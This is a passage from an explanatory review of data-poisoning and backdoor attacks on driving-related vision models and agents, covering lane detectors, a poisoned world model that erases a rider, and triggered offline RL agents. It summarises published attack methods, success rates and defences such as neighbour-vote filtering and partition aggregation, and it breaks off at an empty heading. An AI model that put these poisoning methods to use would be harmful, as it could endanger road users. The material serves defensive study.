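In the "bait" version, the attacker corrupts every picture of one of the two classes and leaves the other clean. The network can then tell the classes apart by the corruption without learning as much about what the objects look like. With a training method that keeps the network's outputs for old classes close to their earlier values, this attack lowered final accuracy over all ten classes from 60.5% to 46.0%. Corrupting both classes in the same way lowered it only to 57.8%. The bait attack did far more harm while altering half as many pictures, which is good evidence that the damage came from the correlation between corruption and class, not from poor image quality.

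The result was less clear in other tests. On CIFAR-100, the two versions did about equal damage overall, although the bait hurt the classes learned afterwards much more. With another learning method, the bait lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3.4 points, but that method had reached just 18.2% without any poison.

The harm depended on training the network in stages. When Pawlak and colleagues trained one network on all ten classes together, the same poisoning left the eight other classes unaffected. In staged training, the network had no clean pictures of earlier classes to counteract the poisoned ones. A carmaker that mixes new pictures with its old ones is closer to training on all the classes together. The attacker also had to corrupt nearly all the pictures in the affected classes, since corrupting 80% of them worked much less well than corrupting them all.

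Pawlak and colleagues also measured how hard the attack is to detect. A developer usually sets aside part of each new batch for validation. If the whole batch comes from a poisoned source, the validation pictures are corrupted too, so accuracy on them looks reasonable even though accuracy on clean pictures is much lower. A developer who validated the classifier on held-out pictures from the manipulated town would overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

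The town's effect may fade if the developer later retrains the classifier on clean data. According to *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022), a backdoor planted once fades gradually as the developer fine-tunes on clean data, and one planted during fine-tuning usually fades sooner than one planted during the original training. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that three established backdoors stopped working after two or three further training stages. They made backdoors last by tying them to neurons that change little from stage to stage, but their attacker had to tamper with the training code or control the training of one whole stage, and someone with a billboard can do neither.

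The general damage in the bait experiment outlasted two clean stages, but those stages contained only new classes. Cars encounter traffic lights every day, so later retraining would include many lights without the attacker's billboards, which should weaken the false rule. An attacker could respond by poisoning again. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of stages from those whose attacks keep pace with the training. In its mathematical model, a defence that checks each stage against others lets learning converge as long as the number of poisoned stages grows more slowly than the total number of stages.

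### Models that adapt while in use

Some models use test-time adaptation, which adjusts them, without labels, to each batch of pictures they classify. This can help when fog or a new camera changes how everything looks. But with no annotator, the model learns from its own answers even when they are wrong.

*R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) exploits this without altering any pixels. The attacker chooses misclassified pictures of one class and submits them repeatedly. Each time, the model adapts as if its wrong answer were correct, often using randomly transformed copies as well, until it assigns the victim class's region to neighbouring classes. On CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-100 with added blur, noise and similar faults, the average error of one recent method rose from 28.9% to 47.3%. On the larger ImageNet-C, most methods lost little accuracy.

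Hoang and colleagues state that the attack succeeds only if the method trains on transformed copies, but in their own results it raised the error of a method that uses none from 29.3% to 42.5% on CIFAR-100-C. The attack also took 500 rounds of 64 pictures each, and the attacker had to see the model's predictions to know which pictures to repeat. A person at the roadside could show a car a confusing object many times but would rarely learn how the car had classified it.

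The damage from an attack depends heavily on the adaptation method. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies overstated the danger by letting the attacker see the model's current weights or other users' pictures. Even without that access, their strongest attack raised the error of TENT, a simple method, on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 73.9%. The same attack raised the error of CoTTA, which averages its weights over time, only from 16.5% to 17.5%.

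The strongest of these attacks causes an error that the attacker chooses. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) aimed to make a model assign pictures with a trigger to one class and treat all others normally. Their attacker knows the original model but not how it adapts. The attacker submits pictures altered by up to 16/255, which are in the same batch as the victim's pictures.

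Pictures in the same batch can affect each other's classifications because many networks rescale each feature by its mean and spread within the batch. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, and its value in the victim's picture is 2.5, which rescales to +0.5. If the attacker's pictures raise the mean to 3 without changing the spread, the same value rescales to −0.5, and the later layers may produce a different classification.

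Nguyen and Nguyen prepared the altered pictures by repeatedly dividing the attacker's images into three groups, which stood in for victims with the trigger, ordinary users and the attacker. They then adjusted the alterations so that the model would put the victims' pictures in the chosen class while its predictions for ordinary pictures stayed steady. These two aims conflicted in nearly every step. In one test, the attack's success rate was 37.65% when they added the aims together and 91.03% when they gave priority to the attack.

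The attack, triggered by a small patch, succeeded in 79–93% of cases on CIFAR-10-C and 88–92% on ImageNet-C, depending on the adaptation method. Averaging the weights, as CoTTA does, cut the success rate on CIFAR-10-C to about 13%, but the rate rose to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and mirrored the submitted pictures.

The patch could be a real object in front of a camera, although Nguyen and Nguyen added it digitally. The other half of the attack, which requires precisely altered pixels, is harder to carry out on the road. A shared online service accepts pictures from strangers and may process them together with everyone else's, but an outsider can't insert such pixels into a car that adapts only to its own camera frames. The attacker would have to change the scene instead, with much less control over what the network receives.

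## Lane detectors and driving models trained on poisoned data

Most experiments on poisoned classifiers stop at a wrong label and do not test how it would affect a car's driving. Researchers have also poisoned models that affect driving more directly, namely lane detectors, a model that predicts the next moments of a drive, and agents that control steering and throttle. These studies differ in how far they follow the effects of the poisoning towards the car's actual behaviour.

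### Mud and cones on the road

A lane detector marks the lane lines in a camera image as rows of points. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues planted backdoors in four lane detectors, using a patch of mud or a traffic cone on the road as the trigger. They used an image generator to blend the trigger into a tenth of the training pictures, and changed the labels of those pictures to shift the lane lines 60 pixels sideways, rotate them by 9 degrees or remove them. As in *BadNets*, the attacker has access to the training set and writes false labels.

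When an attack moves or rotates lane lines, its success rate is the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the attacker's target. When it removes lines, the success rate is the share of lines that vanish. On CULane, a large dataset with many busy city scenes, the mud trigger moved 74.2% of the points in the LaneATT detector. LaneATT's accuracy on clean images was also 74.2%, so the attack moved about as many points as the detector could normally find. The attack was less successful on another detector, ADNet, where it moved 68.2% of the points even though clean accuracy was higher, at 82.4%.

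Liao and colleagues report an average gain of 10.87% over earlier methods, but the lead over the best earlier method is smaller. Averaged over all four detectors and both datasets in their results, the new attack succeeds about 81% of the time, compared with about 75% for the best earlier one. The more important change is probably that the new attack uses mud, which looks natural on a road, whereas the older method uses a conspicuous overlay.

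They also painted the trigger where the detector's loss was most sensitive to changes in the pixels. Positions chosen for LaneATT gave a success rate of 71.5% on a different architecture, RESA, compared with 76.9% for positions chosen for RESA and 69.4% for random ones. Careful placement lost most of its benefit on the other network, but the attack worked nearly as well with random placement. Each detector learns the link between mud and displaced lanes from the false labels in its training data.

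The physical test used 100 photographs of cones on four closed roads, taken by day and night. The attack on the poisoned LaneATT had a success rate of 57% on these, and 62% on 50 photographs of real mud. The model's training data included no pictures from those roads, so a drop from the digital results was to be expected.

None of these tests used the detector's output to steer a car. The pixel measure is also a poor guide to distance on the ground, since 60 pixels near the horizon cover far more road than 60 pixels just ahead of the car. An evasion attack gives some reason to expect a steering error. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch resembling dirt on the road that shifted the detected lane to the left, and an automated lane-centring system steered to follow it.

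### A rider who disappears

A video world model predicts future camera frames from recent ones, and some experimental driving systems plan their path from the model's internal representation of that future. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned VaViM, an open world model, and examined the paths that its companion planner, VaVAM, chose.

The model sees the first four frames of each eight-frame training clip and learns to predict the last four. In 5% of the clips, Shuai and colleagues inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. The model thus learned to predict that this rider would disappear a moment later. The attack requires no false labels because the later frames serve as the correct answer. Someone watching a whole clip might notice the rider vanish, although an oncoming rider also leaves the picture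 when passing the car.

Shuai and colleagues then froze the poisoned world model and trained the planner on clean driving recordings. The word "transferable" in the paper's title refers to the false prediction passing from the world model to this planner, not to the poison working on another architecture. The experiments cover only one world model with one planner. The nearest precedent is the *BadNets* network for American traffic signs, whose backdoor partly survived when its last layers were retrained on clean Swedish signs.

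In the table, a rider counts as vanished only if the rider is absent from all four predicted frames. The planner "drives on" if its path continues forward where the car should have slowed or stopped.

| World model and object in view | Vanishes from prediction | Planner drives on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
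| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider, sometimes in fewer than four frames | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| 5% poisoned, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

Nearly all the percentages in the first three rows match fractions of 80, which suggests a test of about 80 clips.

The rider in blue and the yellow bicycle produced the full failure far less often than the yellow rider, so the model learned to erase that rider specifically. Their rates are still about 2 and 2.5 times the clean model's 12.5% rate with the yellow rider. The poison may have made the model somewhat worse at keeping track of cyclists in general. Testing the clean model on the same control objects would show whether it did.

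Shuai and colleagues argue that the planner drives on because the model predicts a clear road. The clean model's errors support this explanation. When the rider disappeared from its predictions, the planner drove on in about two thirds of cases, compared with about 6% when the rider remained. The results for the poisoned models fit the explanation less well. At 2.5% poisoning, the figures imply that the planner drove on in every case where the rider was still visible in at least one predicted frame. One possible reason is that the planner uses the model's internal features rather than the predicted frames, and the rider may disappear from the features first. If so, a developer who checked the predicted video for missing riders would overlook some of the dangerous cases.

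Shuai and colleagues could not count collisions because their test was open-loop, meaning the planner produced a path for recorded footage and no car followed it. A moving car replans many times a second, so it has more chances to detect the rider. But the rider is also the trigger, so the poisoned model might miss them each time.

### Other cars as the trigger

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) let the poisoned model drive in a simulator called MetaDrive. Their agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives to train an agent to choose actions that lead to high rewards. Each recording lists what the car sensed, what it did and what reward it received.

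The attacker in this study works for an outside annotation company and can change the recorded actions and rewards, but does not know the training algorithm. In one version of the attack, two cars pass the agent's car at the same time, one on each side. The poisoned recordings show the agent responding with a sudden left turn and receiving a large reward. Poisoned recordings made up 10% of the data.

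With an algorithm called COptiDICE, the poisoned agent failed to reach its destination in every test drive with this trigger, on easy, medium and hard maps. An untampered agent failed in 0%, 23% and 18% of drives on the same maps. With a more complicated trigger, in which one car brakes while another overtakes, the poisoned agent failed in 90%, 73% and 56% of drives. On the hard map, the trigger did not raise the failure rate of an agent trained with a different algorithm, which imitates the recorded actions (31% with the trigger, 35% without it), but it did make the car stray much further from an untampered agent's path.

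At first, manoeuvres similar to the trigger, such as a single car passing, also set off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues therefore added an equal number of these near misses to the training data, paired with the correct response. For the two triggers they tested this way, the failure rate after a near miss fell from 78–100% to about 10% on the medium and hard maps.

They also found that simultaneous passing on both sides made up 0.13% of passing events in recordings of real American traffic, which they consider rare enough for a hidden trigger. But at that rate, a car that others pass a hundred times a day would meet the trigger about once a week with no attacker present. A large fleet would soon have unexplained crashes, which might expose the backdoor.

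The study shows that a backdoor in a driving agent can make a simulated car crash. It is weaker evidence that perception errors lead to driving errors, because the attacker wrote the dangerous action directly into the training data. The agent also received distances and other measurements from the simulator instead of classifying camera images.

### From a misread sign to a missed stop

In a car with separate perception and planning software, a misread sign affects the driving only if the error passes through several other components. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from evasion attacks. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes attacks that aim for a specific error, chosen for its effect on the car, from attacks that aim for any error. Targeted attacks are more effective but require knowledge of the whole system,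 which attackers often lack.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five combinations of a detector and an attack that uses a printed pattern meant to hide a stop sign. They filmed the altered signs on a real road, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The detectors missed the sign in up to 71.2% of cases, but the simulated car stopped correctly every time at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

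The distance at which the misses occurred explains this result. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign from the car's detector most of the time beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of cases. The tracker then kept the sign in memory, and the car braked. Tracking gave much less protection when Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around it and the car's braking distance, and the share of drives in which the car ran the stop sign rose by around 70 percentage points.

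### Commercial cars

Largely the same group later tested attacks on commercially sold cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They put printed patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from the cars' sign recognition. They did not alter the cars' training data, so the results are about evasion, not poisoning.

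Only 2 of 30 combinations (6.67%) of attack, substitute model, sign and car succeeded. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unseen academic models. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three attempts. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that printed signs consistently fooled the system in one car on a test track, but these later results show that success on one car reveals little about others.

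Part of the explanation may be that the cars store signs they have detected. In one test, the researchers showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, and three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, but a fake sign has to be recognised only once.

Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and an attack succeeds in each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

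chance of hiding a sign = x^m, and chance of planting a fake one = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of planting a fake one is 97%. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) relies on the same asymmetry. Its posters, such as one with a ghost in place of the word "STOP", were recognized as stop signs in 85.4% of video frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. The paper argues that a car with such a memory would accept the sign even at night.

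A memory for signs cannot explain all the failed attacks, though, because the one car without one resisted every attack. The only car that the hiding attacks fooled has one. The tests also took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes more than 20 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 at 30 mph, so it had many more chances than usual to detect the sign.

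Wang and colleagues did not test errors in which a poisoned classifier classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, as opposed to missing a sign or detecting one that isn't there. They reason that the effect of such an error depends on how the car handles conflicting readings. If the car keeps its first reading, the error has to occur while the sign is still far away to matter. If later readings replace earlier ones, only the last reading counts for a speed limit sign, while for a stop sign the driver may see the right and wrong symbols one after the other.

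To make the car miss the stop sign, the poison would have to work in all five stretches. Bullseye Polytope with five views succeeded on about half of the unseen angles of a car, which gives the same 3% chance of success in all five. The best gradient-matching attack on photographs of cars succeeded about 90% of the time, which gives a 59% chance. Both estimates are probably too low, because neighbouring views of one object look alike and a poison tends to succeed or fail on them together. But both rely on success rates for cars, and signs may be harder to attack.

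Even a fully successful attack would often change only a symbol on the dashboard. The systems in these four cars assist a driver, who can still see the sign.

### Maps and other sensors

If a car's map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car could rely on the map even when its camera reads the sign as something else. Robotaxis such as Waymo's use detailed maps, but ordinary cars may not use them to check signs. For 12 of 13 car brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the system used anything but the camera.

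Lidar and radar would still detect the rider whom the poisoned world model erases, and a planner that used them might brake. They are much less useful for telling a 30 speed limit sign from an 80, because the signs differ in their painted numbers. Combining sensors can also fail, because an attacker can try to deceive them together. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that places false lidar points where they match the camera image, and its designers tested it against three ways of fusing the two sensors.

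Maps are least useful for new or temporary signs, and developers are also most likely to collect fresh images and fine-tune the classifier for these signs.

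## Detecting and withstanding poisoned fine-tuning data

Accuracy on clean pictures, which developers usually check after fine-tuning, is almost useless for detecting a targeted attack. The attacker changes the model's answer for one picture, which is normally not in the developer's test set. Even if it were, one more error among the 12,630 test pictures of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark would lower accuracy by only 0.008 percentage points.

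Aghakhani and colleagues found that raising the number of Bullseye Polytope poisons from three to ten doubled the attack's success rate, while accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures fell only from 91.92% to 91.60%. A developer could easily attribute that difference of 32 pictures to chance. Han and colleagues note that checking accuracy on clean test pictures also misses backdoors, because those pictures do not contain the trigger.

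### Filtering by neighbours and by distance

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes finding poisoned pictures before training by comparing each training picture with its neighbours in feature space.

1. Run every training picture through the feature extractor and record its features.
2. For each picture, find the k other pictures with the closest features.
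3. Find the most common label among those k pictures.
4. Discard the picture if its own label is a different one.

In the one-feature example, the poison is labelled "speed limit" and has the value 3.6. It is 1.4 away from the stop signs at 5 and 2.6 away from the speed-limit signs at 1, so its nearest neighbours are stop signs and the filter discards it. Feature-collision poisons cannot easily avoid being filtered out, because they have to lie near the target to work, and the examples around the target usually belong to the other class.

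Poisons that lie close together can support each other's labels in the vote among the k nearest neighbours. But with five poisons and k = 10, a poison has at most four others among its neighbours, and if the other six are stop signs, its label is outvoted. Peri and colleagues therefore want k to be more than twice the number of poisons. Since the developer doesn't know that number, they recommend setting k to one to two times the number of pictures in the largest class.

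They also tested an older filter based on distance to a centroid. For each class c with n_c pictures, the developer computes the average features

m_c = (1/n_c) Σ f(x),

measures the distance ‖f(x) − m_c‖ for every picture in the class, and discards a fixed fraction μ of the class, starting with the most distant. In the example, the speed-limit centroid is close to 1, so the poison at 3.6 goes first. This test always discards something, even when the data is clean.

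The neighbour vote found 799 of 800 poisons across 16 feature collision attacks, each with 50 poisons in the CIFAR-10 training set, and discarded 0.6% of the clean pictures. The centroid test found 395 of the poisons and stopped half of the attacks. Both filters found nearly all the poisons in Convex Polytope attacks, which had five poisons among 500 pictures, but the vote discarded 4.3% of the clean pictures and the centroid test 9.1%. Discarding a random tenth of the data stopped a third of the Convex Polytope attacks. A random tenth includes at least one of five poisons 41% of the time, which suggests that removing a single poison often stops the attack.

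### What more poisons do to the filters

Aghakhani and colleagues tested both filters on Bullseye Polytope, again with 500 fine-tuning pictures, 50 in each class.

| Filter | 5 poisons: pictures discarded | 5 poisons: attack success | 10 poisons: pictures discarded | 10 poisons: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.5% | 0 | 57.75% |
| Neighbour vote, k = 1 | 36 | 20.5% | 39 | 49.25% |
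| Neighbour vote, k = 10 | 26 | 0% | 28 | 26.5% |
| Neighbour vote, k = 22 | 27 | 0% | 31 | 0.25% |
| Centroid test, μ = 4% | 20 | 30.5% | 20 | 53.25% |
| Centroid test, μ = 10% | 50 | 0.25% | 50 | 37.5% |
| Centroid test, μ = 20% | 100 | 0.5% | 100 | 0.25% |

With five poisons, or 1% of the data, full protection required discarding about 5% of the pictures using the neighbour vote and 10% using the centroid test. Most of the discarded pictures were therefore clean. These pictures least resemble the rest of their class, and in a set of road signs they may be the faded or snow-covered signs that the developer most wanted to collect.

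Adding more poisons defeats the centroid test because it moves the centroid. Suppose half of 50 "speed limit" pictures are poisons at 3.6 and the other half are genuine signs at 1. The centroid is then at 2.3, and every picture is 1.3 away from it, so distance no longer separates the two groups. The test did similarly poorly in the experiment with 25 poisons, where discarding 40% of the fine-tuning data lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

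The neighbour vote is more robust because the developer can raise k. It detected all 25 poisons once k reached about twice their number. But when poisons outnumber the genuine pictures of the target's class, most of a poison's neighbours are other poisons, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that most of the poisons then went undetected. This can happen when a developer adds a rare sign with only a dozen pictures.

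Peri and colleagues found that their filter became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than 70% as many pictures as the others. As a partial remedy, they duplicated the pictures of each class until all classes were the same size, and counted the duplicates' votes too. The filter then stopped nearly every attack at all the ratios they tried.

Duplication does not help if the target belongs to none of the classifier's classes. A newly introduced road sign would be such a target. When Aghakhani and colleagues used pictures of flowers as targets for a classifier of animals and vehicles, the attack still succeeded in 66% of cases with k = 50. Stopping it completely required k above 150, which removed more than 70 pictures from the training data, 45 of them clean.

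### Checking every layer

Both filters look only at the final features, and gradient matching does not require the poisons to resemble the target there. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, compare pictures at many depths of the network instead. They use its batch normalisation layers, which rescale features by their mean and spread. For each such layer i, they record the mean μ_i and variance σ_i² of every channel, the output of one filter across the picture. They do the same for each class as a whole. The distance between picture x and class c is

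d(x, c) = Σ_i γ_i [β D(μ_i(x), μ_i(c)) + (1 − β) D(σ_i²(x), σ_i²(c))],

where D is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, γ_i sets the weight of each layer, and β balances means against variances. If a picture is closer to some other class than to the class on its label, the filter discards it.

The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded after filtering, averaged over four networks. It counts only attacks that had worked without a defence. Spectral Signatures, an older filter, discards images that stand out along the direction in which the features vary most.

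| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching | Clean accuracy after filtering Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 8.39% | 66.05% | 47.73% | 87.43% |
| Spectral Signatures | 2.87% | 55.37% | 66.04% | 66.99% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | 2.90% | 4.17% | 3.95% | 89.57% |

Training on clean data alone gave 89.64% accuracy, so the new filter barely reduced accuracy. A fourth method, EPIC, discards images whose gradients are isolated during training. It stopped every attack on the one network it was tested on, but that network's accuracy fell to 74% or lower.

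The poisons made up 14% of the fine-tuning data, which is 70 of 500 pictures if the percentage refers to that set. Each class had 50 pictures, so the poisons would have outnumbered the genuine pictures of the target's class. Aghakhani and colleagues had found that the neighbour vote stops working when this happens, which probably explains much of its poor result here. The vote did considerably better with fewer poisons.

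The filter also worked when the feature extractor was trained on a different but similar image dataset, with 4.44% of Bullseye Polytope attacks succeeding. The filter needs an extractor that exists before the poisoned data arrives, so it suits fine-tuning but not training from scratch.

### Learning from a few confirmed poisons

Other filters compare new data with a reference set of pictures that the developer has verified as clean. This set has to be very clean. Han and colleagues cite tests in which one poisoned picture in a reference set of 100 made one detector worse than random guessing.

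Their own method, SAGE, uses confirmed poisons as well as confirmed clean pictures. They first train a separate feature extractor on other data, so that pictures with the same label end up close together. For each unverified picture, they then compute

poison score = Σ_j g_j exp(τ s_j) / Σ_j exp(τ s_j),

where s_j is its similarity to verified picture j, g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. Suppose τ is 10 and the picture has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poison, and 0.6 and 0.5 to two clean pictures. Its score is then about 0.94, and the filter would flag it.

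The method fits no parameters to the verified images, so it can work with very few of them. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. At most 5% of the attacks still succeeded. The method discarded less than 2% of the data, and at least half of what it discarded was poison. Having clean, verified images from every class mattered more than having many of them.

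A carmaker would have difficulty finding the first poisoned examples. Forensic work after an incident could uncover some, but a developer facing its first attack would have none.

### Attackers who expect a defence

Aghakhani and colleagues tested filters against an attacker who did not know that the developer used one. They point out that an informed attacker could add more poisons near the first ones to win the neighbour vote or shift the centroid towards them. De Gaspari and colleagues likewise tested their filter against existing attacks, not one designed to evade it. They argue that any successful poison has to move towards the target's class, but an attacker could look for poisons that move just far enough to work without changing their nearest class.

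Backdoors can also survive attempts to remove them from a trained model. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) tests a backdoor on German traffic signs against three defences that fine-tune the model again. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor still worked in 84.12%, 89.81% and 71.29% of cases after the three defences. After two of them, it worked more often with 0.5% of the data poisoned than with 5%. Further fine-tuning on clean data therefore isn't a reliable way to remove backdoors, although it tends to weaken older ones.

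Two recent surveys report that defences are weak against poisoning attacks that use correct labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that label checks and simple spectral filters miss these poisons because they lie in or near the normal range of the data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls defences largely ineffective against them, but the works it cites for this are from 2021 and 2022. The newer filters of De Gaspari and Han did much better, at least against attackers who did not try to evade them.

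### Changing how the model learns

A developer can also leave the poisons in the data and make training less sensitive to them. Peri and colleagues tried adversarial training, which also helps against error-minimising noise. The resulting features respond less to faint patterns, including those in poisons. Adversarial training stopped 98.6% of the Convex Polytope attacks without discarding any images.

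Adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 94% to 85%, which means two and a half times as many errors. The 98.6% may somewhat overstate the protection, because the attacker made the poisons using ordinary networks. An attacker who expected adversarial training could train the substitute networks the same way.

Another approach limits how much any one picture can change the model. Before each update, the developer shortens every picture's gradient g to a maximum length C,

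g′ = g × min(1, C/‖g‖),

and usually adds random noise to the average. If C is 1 and a poison's gradient has a length of 5, its influence falls to a fifth. But gradient matching works through the direction of many gradients that add up, and shortening them does not change their direction. An unfamiliar genuine sign also produces a long gradient, so the limit slows the learning of exactly the pictures that the developer collected, and the noise lowers accuracy further.

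With enough noise, this procedure gives differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the outcome of training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that differential privacy can provide statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings. In its simplest form, changing one training picture multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^a, for a fixed number a, and changing m pictures multiplies it by at most e^(ma). Suppose a is 1 and the model has a 0.1% chance of misreading the target after clean training. Five poisoned pictures could then raise that chance to at most about 15%. For ten, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

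A third option is to train the feature extractor so that the classes lie further apart, which forces the attacker to change the poisoned images more. Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan (2020), in *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss*, used a loss that gathers each class around its own centre, then discarded images that were unlikely given their label. On handwritten digits, the poisons became visibly distorted and easy to filter. The study was small and its CIFAR-10 network had not finished training, so it shows little about photographs.

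### A vote among separately trained models

None of the filters is guaranteed to stop a cleverer attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead proves that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction, whatever the poisoned examples look like.

One defense divides the training pictures into k groups and trains a separate network on each. Each picture's group depends only on the picture itself, in practice on the sum of its pixel values, so adding a poisoned picture cannot move other pictures between groups. The defense also sorts the pictures and fixes the random numbers used in training, so that an unchanged group always produces the same network. Every network then classifies each new picture, and the defense outputs the most common prediction.

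Suppose that 50 networks vote on a stop sign, with 35 votes for "stop" and 15 for "speed limit". If each altered training picture reaches only one network, it can change at most one vote. Nine altered pictures could at worst make the result 26 to 24, and the sign would still be a stop sign. Ten could produce a tie at 25, which the attacker might win. In general, the number of changes that the vote can withstand is

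(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

In the published method, however, altering a picture usually changes its pixel sum and moves it to another group. One network then loses a clean picture and another gains a poisoned one, so Levine and Feizi count each alteration as a deletion plus an insertion. The vote of 35 to 15 therefore guarantees the result against nine insertions or deletions, but only four altered pictures. A developer could raise the guarantee back to nine altered pictures by grouping pictures by something the attacker cannot change, such as a number assigned at collection.

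The same guarantee covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this holds only if the trigger does not already fool the networks without any poisoning. A sticker that works as an evasion attack, for example, would still fool them.

### Guarantees for traffic signs

On the German signs, Levine and Feizi's 50 networks were 89.20% accurate when they voted together, though each had learned from only about 780 pictures and was 73.94% accurate by itself. For at least half of the test pictures, the combined answer was correct and guaranteed not to change if an attacker inserted or deleted up to 20 training pictures, or altered up to ten. With 100 networks, the combined accuracy fell to 55.90% and the median guarantee fell to four insertions or deletions. Using more networks raises the largest possible guarantee but leaves each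 network with less data, so they agree less often.

Two later methods get stronger guarantees from the same division of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each picture to several networks in a known pattern, which allows a tighter bound on the damage each picture can do. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every network chooses between the two leading classes, so networks that first voted for a third class also count. Its strongest version trains 32 networks on each group and averages their scores.

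The table gives the share of German test pictures with a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Insertions or deletions | Altered pictures | Deep Partition Aggregation | Finite Aggregation | Run-Off Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 82.32% | 83.52% | 83.67% |
| 10 | 5 | 74.15% | 76.26% | 77.93% |
| 15 | 7 | 64.14% | 66.32% | 70.67% |
| 20 | 10 | about 50% | 49.68% | 58.38% |
| 22 | 11 | not given | 38.31% | 49.61% |
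| Networks trained | | 50 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Networks that need less data may bring a larger gain. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if learning to classify a picture takes at least n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisons in a training set of N. They prove this for several simplified problems. The conjecture implies that voting among separate networks is close to the best possible defence, provided each network learns as efficiently as it can.

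In a test on the German traffic signs, stronger data augmentation brought the networks to the same accuracy with a quarter to a third of the data. The developer could then divide the data into more groups, and the vote tolerated more than three times as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. If that holds for the median picture, the guarantee rises from 20 insertions or deletions to over 60.

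Ten altered pictures are only 0.026% of the German training set, whereas attacks on networks trained from scratch often altered 1%. The green-rectangle backdoor used hundreds to over a thousand pictures. The guarantee is therefore more useful against an outsider who can place only a handful of pictures.

Rare signs are again the weak point. If a carmaker has 200 pictures of a new sign and divides them among 50 networks, each network gets about four. Their predictions for the sign will vary, and a close vote gives only a weak guarantee. Last-layer fine-tuning could ease this, since all 50 last layers could share a feature extractor that the developer trained earlier on trusted data. A last layer can learn more from four examples when the features are already good, and one extractor with 50 last layers takes much less compute than 50 networks.

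The newest guarantees cover false labels but not yet altered images. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the older assumption that one change is enough to turn a network's vote. It calculates how many false labels each network can withstand and combines the results. Suppose ten networks vote seven to three, and each of the seven can withstand 29 false labels. The attacker then needs at least 60 to force a tie, whereas the older calculation would assume that two are enough. On CIFAR-10, ten groups gave a median guarantee up to 26.5% higher than 1,000 groups had given under the older calculation. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

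### Records, tests and legal duties

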